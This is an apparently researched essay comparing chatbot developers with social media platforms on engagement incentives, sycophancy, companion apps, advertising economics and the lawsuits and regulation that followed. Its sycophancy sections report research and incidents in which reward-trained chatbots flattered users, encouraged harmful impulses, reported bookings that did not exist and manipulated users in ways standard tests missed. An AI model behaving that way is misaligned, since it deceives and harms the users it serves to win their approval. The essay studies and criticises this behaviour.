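A single case doesn't justify so much confidence. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often something happens, then sees it happen in s of n cases. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it will happen in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has seen one industry fail to restrain itself should therefore raise their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 that the next will fail too. Even this assumes that the two industries are alike and that nobody picked the first because it had gone badly.

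Rivals have sometimes accepted limits, and these cases suggest what makes an agreement possible.

In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on radio and television if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The companies had been spending much of their advertising money to take customers from one another, so a shared limit suited them. The ban also ended the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had carried alongside the advertisements, and Americans bought more cigarettes in 1971 than in 1970. Ichihashi and Kim find that a shared limit can suit competing platforms too. In their model, when it is costly to make a service addictive, platforms make their services so addictive that all of them would earn more under a shared cap. The cap also helps users in the model, but the cigarette case suggests that a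 limit can suit an industry without protecting the public.

In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of them. The largest, DuPont, had supported an international limit the year before, when it was already working on substitutes it could sell. The limit also covered its competitors, so DuPont could cut production without losing the market to them.

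Amodei prefers the example of the Cold War, when the superpowers capped their missiles but each kept enough to deter the other. He wrote in his September essay that slowing AI from extremely fast to somewhat fast would likewise give up little strategic advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union did freeze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, and each could count the other's by satellite. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries then added more.

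Biologists went further in 1974, when they paused certain gene-splicing experiments. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The biologists had little money at stake because the industry that grew out of their work had hardly begun.

Adding these four cases to social media gives one failure in five, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of another at 2/7, or 29%. Neither this figure nor the earlier 2/3 is a forecast, because the estimate depends almost entirely on which cases one counts, and these four are well known partly because they produced agreements.

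The details of these cases are more informative than their number. In each, the parties could see whether others were complying, a government enforced the limit, or the parties gave up little by holding back. Frontier AI has some of these advantages, since there are few leading developers and they need enormous data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* considers verification promising because outsiders can monitor energy use, supply chains and construction. But a company that improves its methods can make faster progress with the same data centre, much as the superpowers put more warheads on the same missiles. AI developers would also give up far more by holding back than the cigarette makers did. Amodei accepts that, unless China agrees to slow down too, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

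Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, compares AI companies to airlines. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, he said that airlines count it as success when flights are on time and nobody has crashed for years, and asked why AI companies should not do the same. Airlines compete hard on price, but they don't accept more crashes in order to do so. A crash is impossible to hide, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators publish the cause. AI failures seldom meet all these conditions, though a law requiring companies to report incidents would bring them closer.

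### Three versions of the claim

People who compare AI with social media may mean any of three claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

The claim that governments will again be late to regulate assumes the least, because it needs no theory of why companies misbehave. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) recount that at a Senate hearing in May 2023, members of both parties agreed that Congress must not repeat its mistakes with social media. The prediction has been only half right. Legislators took up AI within months of ChatGPT's release, and some American states passed laws within three years, much faster than they acted on social media. But the federal government withdrew its own reporting rules, and AI has changed faster than social media feeds did, so even a shorter delay may be too long.

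A moderate claim is that AI companies, like platforms, will fail to restrain themselves, even if their reasons differ. This is probably true when restraint requires a large sacrifice. Platforms gave up engagement when the loss was small or when they gained something else, and AI developers have been more willing to let in inspectors than to slow down alone. But AI companies have a shorter and more mixed record. Anthropic says it delayed its Mythos model and turned away customers in China at real cost, and it is hard to find a platform that gave up as much. If a developer held back a leading model for many months while a rival sold an equally capable one, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

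The strongest claim, that the same incentive drives both industries, does not hold in general. Removing advertising would mainly weaken the platforms' incentive, while removing rivals would mainly weaken the AI developers'. An exception may be a company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot, or that trains the chatbot on whatever makes them come back, because it has the platforms' incentive as well as the AI developers'.

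## Engagement incentives in chatbots

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions is doing much what Facebook did when it ranked posts by expected likes and comments. But a chatbot can write new flattery for each user, about that person's own plans and quarrels, while a feed can only show what people have already written.

### How ratings can reward flattery

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, then train it on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most here. The model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and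 whether users like it. The company weights each signal, as a platform weights the terms in its ranking score.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell homemade candles. One possible reply says the plan would probably lose money, and another calls it inspired. The company's main signal, which measures accuracy and helpfulness, scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Half of users would give the candid reply a thumbs-up, compared with 80% for the flattering one.

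| Reply (all numbers invented) | Main signal | Chance of a thumbs-up | Score if a thumbs-up weighs 0.5 | Score if it weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Above a weight of about 0.67, the training favours flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The user rates the answer within seconds but may not find out about the candle market for a year.

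Researchers had shown that such training could go badly wrong before it did so in a popular product. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure.

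Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users' worst impulses, and the booking assistant was reporting bookings that did not exist or sometimes trying to talk users out of their trips. In these experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. When the therapy experiment was repeated with only 2% of users doing so, the model still gave them harmful advice but behaved properly with almost everyone else.

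Some of this was easier in a simulation than it would be with real users, because each simulated user came with a background description, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent. Real users come with no such description, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have something close to one. The model was also tiny by today's standards. The finding that has held up best is that the problem was hard to detect. The retrained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and an average over all users would also have hidden the problem. Adding safety examples to the training and filtering out bad conversations had limited success, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

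### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

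OpenAI then ran automated tests on the combined model, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

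The managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few experts' unease. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

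OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It tentatively concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the new signal from users had probably made this worse. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

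This is the clearest case of an AI developer repeating a platform's mistake. The metrics improved while the product got worse, as happened with Bing's faulty search results. It is not evidence of a competitive race, because OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. The company asked users whether they liked the answers, which sounds like good practice, and did not train the model to keep people talking for longer.

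OpenAI's quick withdrawal also differs from Facebook's treatment of the angry reaction, which took more than a year to fix. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but this flattery was unusually easy to see, because users could post screenshots of absurd compliments. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

A developer that makes its chatbot less agreeable can expect some customers to object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the old model's warmth and complained that they had lost something like a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These users may have had good reasons to object, since a chatbot can be warm without giving bad advice.

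### Advice that people like too much

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common flattery by AI models is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models from about seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, thousands of requests for personal advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

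The Reddit comparison is a little harsh. The researchers selected posts on which the forum's verdict had gone against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. Individual readers may well have disagreed with the verdict. The researchers tried other baselines, including paid raters, and reached similar conclusions.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

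| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% to 15% higher across all three | 9% to 15% higher across all three |

Participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

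Making the replies sound cold and mechanical did not reduce their effect on people's judgement, so removing the gushing tone would not be enough to fix the problem. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a warning label would probably do little.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that participants often took them as support. Participants talked to a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done, and part of the difference may come from people backing down under criticism, whether or not they deserved it. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. The study also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and people who say they will return may not do so.

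Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because, though harmful, it also brings people back. This incentive is real, but OpenAI's retreat from sycophancy shows that it can be outweighed when flattery embarrasses the company. The incentive is probably weaker for business customers, since a firm that uses a model to check its accounts loses money if the model praises the accounts instead of finding the errors.

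Flattery may be most dangerous for a small number of people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to run longer when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions or told the user that they had grand significance. The endorsement may have prolonged the conversations, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because deluded people may simply talk for longer and draw out more endorsement as they do.

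### People who use chatbots for company

Flattery is a fault in general-purpose chatbots, which people mostly use for something else, but on companion apps the relationship is the product. The best-known study of these apps appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. A version posted a year earlier, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their conversations, which contained 464,687 messages.

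Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 11.8% of users, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. People who used the app more intensively tended to report higher wellbeing. But among people with the same intensity of use, those who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on the study's wellbeing scale than those who used it mainly for other reasons. The gap was wider among people who used the app heavily for companionship and among those who confided in it most.

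These results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion. Users with few close friends or relatives were indeed more likely to use chatbots for company. If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, lonely people who used them as companions should be doing better than lonely people who did not. The study found no sign of this, which counts against the industry's claim that chatbots can fill that gap, but it does not show that the apps made anyone lonelier.

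In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same team surveyed its participants again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain so, and they later used chatbots more for company and confided in them more. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers allowed for their wellbeing a year earlier.

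This is better evidence than a single survey, but it is still weak. Only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the follow-up survey, and the estimated indirect effects, through time with other people, were only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also measured chatbot use and time with others in that same survey, so the results would look the same if people had turned to the app after their friends moved away.

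A randomised trial can establish the direction of cause, at least over a short period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. Some typed and others talked to a neutral or an engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off, but this correlation does not show that heavier use was the cause. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so it provides little evidence on whether using one at all is good or bad for people.

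Together, the studies give more reason to worry about a minority of heavy, isolated users than about chatbot companionship in general, much as the research on social media did.

### Who pays for a conversation

How hard a company tries to prolong conversations should depend on how it earns money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, contracts with organisations, usage-based fees from developers, and advertising. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000.

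According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion in early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. An annualised figure scales a short period up to a full year, and this one followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Even at $3 billion, advertising would bring in only about $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, whereas a $20-a-month subscriber pays $240. ChatGPT still relies far less on advertising than Facebook does, but its advertising business is growing very fast.

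Companion apps make most of their money from subscriptions and paid extras. Scientific American reports that users typically pay $10 to $20 a month for more control over a companion's looks, character or voice. On Replika, one of the oldest such apps, users must pay before the chatbot can be a partner or spouse. The company therefore earns money when a user's attachment deepens, even if it shows no advertisements.

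The most important economic difference between a chatbot and a feed is the cost of computing. Showing someone another post costs a platform almost nothing, but every chatbot reply uses expensive hardware. The figures below are invented and leave out all costs other than computing.

| Customer (all numbers invented) | What the company earns | Computing cost per hour | Monthly profit at 20 hours | Monthly profit at 40 hours |
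|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed user who sees advertisements | $0.50 an hour | $0.01 | $9.80 | $19.60 |
| Chatbot user who sees advertisements | $0.50 an hour | $0.30 | $4 | $8 |
| Chatbot user who pays a flat fee | $20 a month | $0.30 | $14 | $8 |
| Business that pays for what it uses | $0.45 an hour | $0.30 | $3 | $6 |

If a user doubles their hours, the company's profit doubles in every row except the flat fee, where it falls by $6. The most profitable flat-fee subscriber pays every month and rarely logs in. A business customer that pays by use brings in more profit when it uses the model more, but it sees the bill and can complain if the model pads its answers.

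However, subscribers who rarely log in tend to cancel. Suppose 8% of subscribers cancel each month when they use the chatbot for 20 hours a month. The average subscriber then stays for 12.5 months (1/0.08) and brings in a total profit of $175. If 40 hours of use cut cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber would stay for 25 months and bring in $200, so the company would gain from the extra use. If cancellations fell only to 5%, the total would be $160 and the company would lose. A flat fee therefore gives a company a reason to want frequent, short visits.

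Advertising changes a chatbot company's incentives most for people who use the chatbot for free. Without advertisements, the company loses money on each hour they spend, which it accepts in the hope that they will subscribe. If advertisements bring in $0.20 an hour and computing costs $0.30, longer conversations still lose money. If the computing cost then falls to $0.10, each hour earns $0.10, and the company has the same reason to prolong use as a company that runs a social media feed. Computing has been getting cheaper for years, so the incentive could reverse even if nobody at the company changes their attitude towards users.

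The comparison with a feed may still be too simple, because a conversation's value to advertisers depends on its subject. A two-minute conversation about which dishwasher to buy is valuable, but hours of talk about a divorce may be worth very little. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. That description makes its business look more like a search engine's than a feed's.

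A company with a search-like business may also be tempted to let payment influence its chatbot's advice. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes how a specially trained model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation before an auction selects an advertisement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that ad selection is separate from the system that writes the replies. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a recommendation, but it does not prevent the company from later training the chatbot to steer conversations towards profitable subjects.

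### What companies say they aim for

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It added that people will want to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

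The statement is believable partly because it suits the company's finances. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in August 2025, so OpenAI had good reason to prefer short visits and frequent returns. But return visits are also a measure of engagement, and tracking them is a poor guard against the flattery that OpenAI had just had to correct. Participants in Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so a developer that tracked only return visits would conclude that flattery was useful.

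Some companies have openly trained chatbots to hold people's attention. In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described how they trained software to predict which replies would keep a user talking and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The researchers presented the method as a way to make chatbots more engaging and entertaining, much as YouTube's engineers had presented watch time.

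The most quoted evidence of intent is a planning document from Microsoft. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reported on the company's plan for Scout, an assistant for its office software that can send emails and edit calendars by itself. The first of the plan's three phases was "Make people addicted". The plan described building up skills and tools that would make people depend on Scout every day. According to the document, this was already happening. It listed Omar Shahine, the vice president in charge of Scout, and Jakob Werner, another executive, as its authors, with a note that they had written it with the help of AI.

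Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected the plan two days later. In a message to staff obtained by The Information, he called addiction "absolutely a non goal" and said the company was, if anything, doing the opposite. He wrote that he did not know who was writing and leaking "this nonsense", and that they might want to work elsewhere. The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan* adds that the message went to about 50 senior engineers. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company aimed to give people time back, not more screen time. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* pointed out that its first article had named the authors, and that one of them had announced Scout on Microsoft's own blog.

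The document probably means less than its wording suggests. As at YouTube, the word may have been loose praise. An assistant that answers someone's email could also become indispensable while reducing their screen time. That kind of dependence is closer to a company's reliance on its accounting software. It can still harm users, who may forget how to do the work or find it hard to switch to a rival's product.

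Nadella's message shows that a chief executive now finds the word embarrassing, which was less true at the platforms ten years ago. It does not show how Microsoft judges the Scout team, and at YouTube, targets and pay mattered more than the words people used. If Microsoft rewards staff for how many people use Scout every day, they have a reason to pursue the first phase of the plan under another name.

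### Whether chatbots could calm opinion instead

Some optimists argue that chatbots will have the opposite effect to the one critics attribute to social media feeds. A chatbot writes its own answer rather than rewarding other people for provocative posts. It draws on a far wider range of sources than most people read, and its developer has customers who pay for accuracy. Users can also admit they were wrong without losing face, because the conversation has no audience.

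An experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in Science in 2024 supports the argument. They asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain why and then discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. After three exchanges, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and the reduction was the same size two months later. This change was much larger than the one Meta's researchers got from altering people's feeds for three months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged none of them false.

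But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. Without such an instruction, a chatbot may agree with the user, and a company that trains it on ratings will tend to make it agree more. In one setting that Williams and colleagues simulated, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and after training on their ratings it strongly endorsed even extreme views.

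In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,000 participants to compare chatbots that agree with people and chatbots that challenge them. After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them about a political issue, participants held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it less biased, so people are less likely to choose a chatbot that moderates their opinions.

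Training a chatbot to persuade may also make its answers less reliable. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. A party or government could use such a model to move opinion in whatever direction it liked.

The case that chatbots inform people better than feeds do is stronger than the case that they moderate people's views. Someone who asks when a law takes effect, or whether a photograph is genuine, wants a correct answer and may be annoyed by one meant to please. There is more scope for flattery when the user has already taken a side. However, none of these experiments compared a chatbot with a feed. A fair test would assign some people to follow the news through a chatbot and others through a feed for several months. It would let the chatbot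 users choose what to ask, since people who distrust the official account of an event may never ask a chatbot to argue against them.

Even that test would miss effects on society as a whole. A feed shows different people different things, while a few chatbots give broadly similar answers to hundreds of millions of people. Sound answers could give people who disagree about politics a shared set of facts, but if the answers contain the same mistake, a great many people will make it.

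## What courts and legislatures have done

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996, frees online services from legal responsibility for what their users post. Because most of what a social media feed shows comes from users, the law for decades ended most suits over harm from social media before a jury could hear them.

### Suing over the design

The cases that reached juries in 2026 did so because lawyers switched from suing over users' posts to suing over how the apps were designed. They argued that an app is a product, that its maker must design it with reasonable care and warn of known dangers, and that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made Instagram and YouTube defective. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the lawyers compared the apps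 to a "digital casino". A federal appeals court had helped make such claims possible in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, after their sons died in a speeding car. Snap had built the filter, so the claim did not depend on anybody's post.

The line between design and content is harder to draw for a feed, because infinite scroll would keep few children awake if the content were dull. Kaley, the plaintiff in Los Angeles, testified that she constantly compared herself with others and used beauty filters on her own pictures. Instagram supplied the filters, but other users presumably posted much of what she compared herself with. The jurors had instructions to ignore the content she saw, and nobody can know how well they did so. Other features are easier to separate from content. For example, a company can stop sending midnight notifications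 without removing any posts.

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to end about 2,400 federal suits, arguing that Section 230 covered these claims too. The court rejected the appeal in August 2026. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the judges did not decide whether Section 230 covered the claims, because they had no power to hear the appeal before a trial. They held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Companies therefore have a strong reason to settle, since they must put their executives on the stand and show a jury their documents before an appeals court will decide whether the law protects them.

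### The verdicts of March 2026

The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the jury found that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and did not adequately warn of the danger. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

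These findings are narrower than many headlines suggested. Kaley's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so the harm could have had other causes too. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed. In June the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

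Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, is about equal to its revenue every 11 minutes in 2025. The financial threat comes from the number of similar claims. If each of the 2,400 federal suits ended with a $6 million award, the total would be $14.4 billion. This figure is only illustrative, because some plaintiffs are school districts with quite different losses, and many claims may fail.

TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley before her trial, and since the verdict companies have mostly settled to avoid another one. In May, YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled a school district's claims (Jones and Raymond, 2026, *YouTube, Snap and TikTok settle school district's social media addiction claims*). A second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled on 30 October (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled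 the following Monday. The first trials brought by school districts are due to start in February 2027. Settlements compensate plaintiffs, but they also postpone a ruling on whether the design argument is sound.

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. On 24 March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, where children were exposed to sexual predators. In August a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and warnings on the apps. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children's minds to their pollution, much as an economist would explain an externality.

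However, Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company. He faced the same problem as a manager who would like to drop a harmful feature but fears losing users to a rival. His order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. The judgment has little to do with addictive design. The jury had counted nearly 44 million violations, and the law allows up to $5,000 for each, or almost $220 billion in total. The judge chose about $570 a violation. Meta has signalled that it will appeal.

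### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August, eight days after a trial began in Oakland, California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas, according to PBS. The federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so payments of $1.7 billion a year would be less than 1% of that.

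The design terms of Meta's settlement with California may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a daily time limit and a night-time block for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also mute notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, remove cosmetic-surgery filters and offer teenagers a feed that does not use their personal data. Some terms become stricter if YouTube and TikTok accept similar ones.

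| Term for users under 18 | If Meta is alone | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour per app |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |

These limits restrict engagement directly. Meta gains nothing from a design that would keep a teenager online past two hours, though its incentive below two hours is unchanged. Instagram had expected average daily use of 46 minutes in 2026, so the limit should mainly affect heavy users, who are also the most likely to come to harm. The one-hour limit is less strict than it sounds, because a teenager could still spend an hour on each of Meta's two apps.

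Meta's teen social media settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Meetali Jain, who runs an organisation that sues technology companies, as saying that the agreement relies too much on parents and too little on changing the default algorithms. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general of New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, thought the terms weaker than his state's. The settlement's time limit is stricter, at two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, compared with New Mexico's 90, but parents can lift it.

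The conditional terms are meant to solve the problem that stopped Biedscheid. Meta (2026) argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, and that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each paying a matching sum. Meta would then pay more, but its two main rivals would pay about $10.6 billion between them and lose any advantage from having looser rules.

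Meta's settlement with state attorneys general can look public-spirited or self-interested, depending on which part of it one reads. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) notes that some critics call it "regulatory capture via litigation". That description would be fairer if Meta had written terms that only it could afford, but Google and TikTok's owner are also rich. The price of joining may still deter them. A rival that declines keeps its money and its teenage users, but risks being sued by the same states later.

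An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations do not bind the company. The reports will apparently be confidential, so parents and outside researchers may learn little from them.

### Europe's rules on addictive design

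The European Union chose regulation over lawsuits. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike a lawsuit such as Kaley's, enforcement under the act does not require proof that a particular user was harmed.

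The law produced one quick result. In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos. In August, less than four months later, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. The rewards were a plain case of engagement optimisation, but they were also a small, recent feature that the company could easily give up.

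The Commission's investigation of TikTok's main feed has taken far longer. It began in February 2024, and the Commission published preliminary findings in February 2026. It concluded provisionally that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law, because TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. It also found that users could too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. The Commission suggested that TikTok switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as false, and it can reply to them before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

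The European Commission has been investigating since May 2024 whether Meta's Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In October 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That finding concerns disclosure, but regulators need such data to prove a case about design.

The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act would make addictive design a legal category. Their reach would depend on how they define it. A list of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay would be easy to enforce but would miss a chatbot that keeps people talking by flattering them. A definition based on effects, such as encouraging compulsive use, could cover the chatbot, but it would require regulators to distinguish compulsion from enthusiasm, which Kleinberg's model suggests they cannot do from usage figures alone.

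### Rules for frontier AI developers

American states have regulated frontier AI developers mainly by requiring them to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the companies that train the largest models and applies most strictly to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess the risk of a catastrophe, defined roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns.

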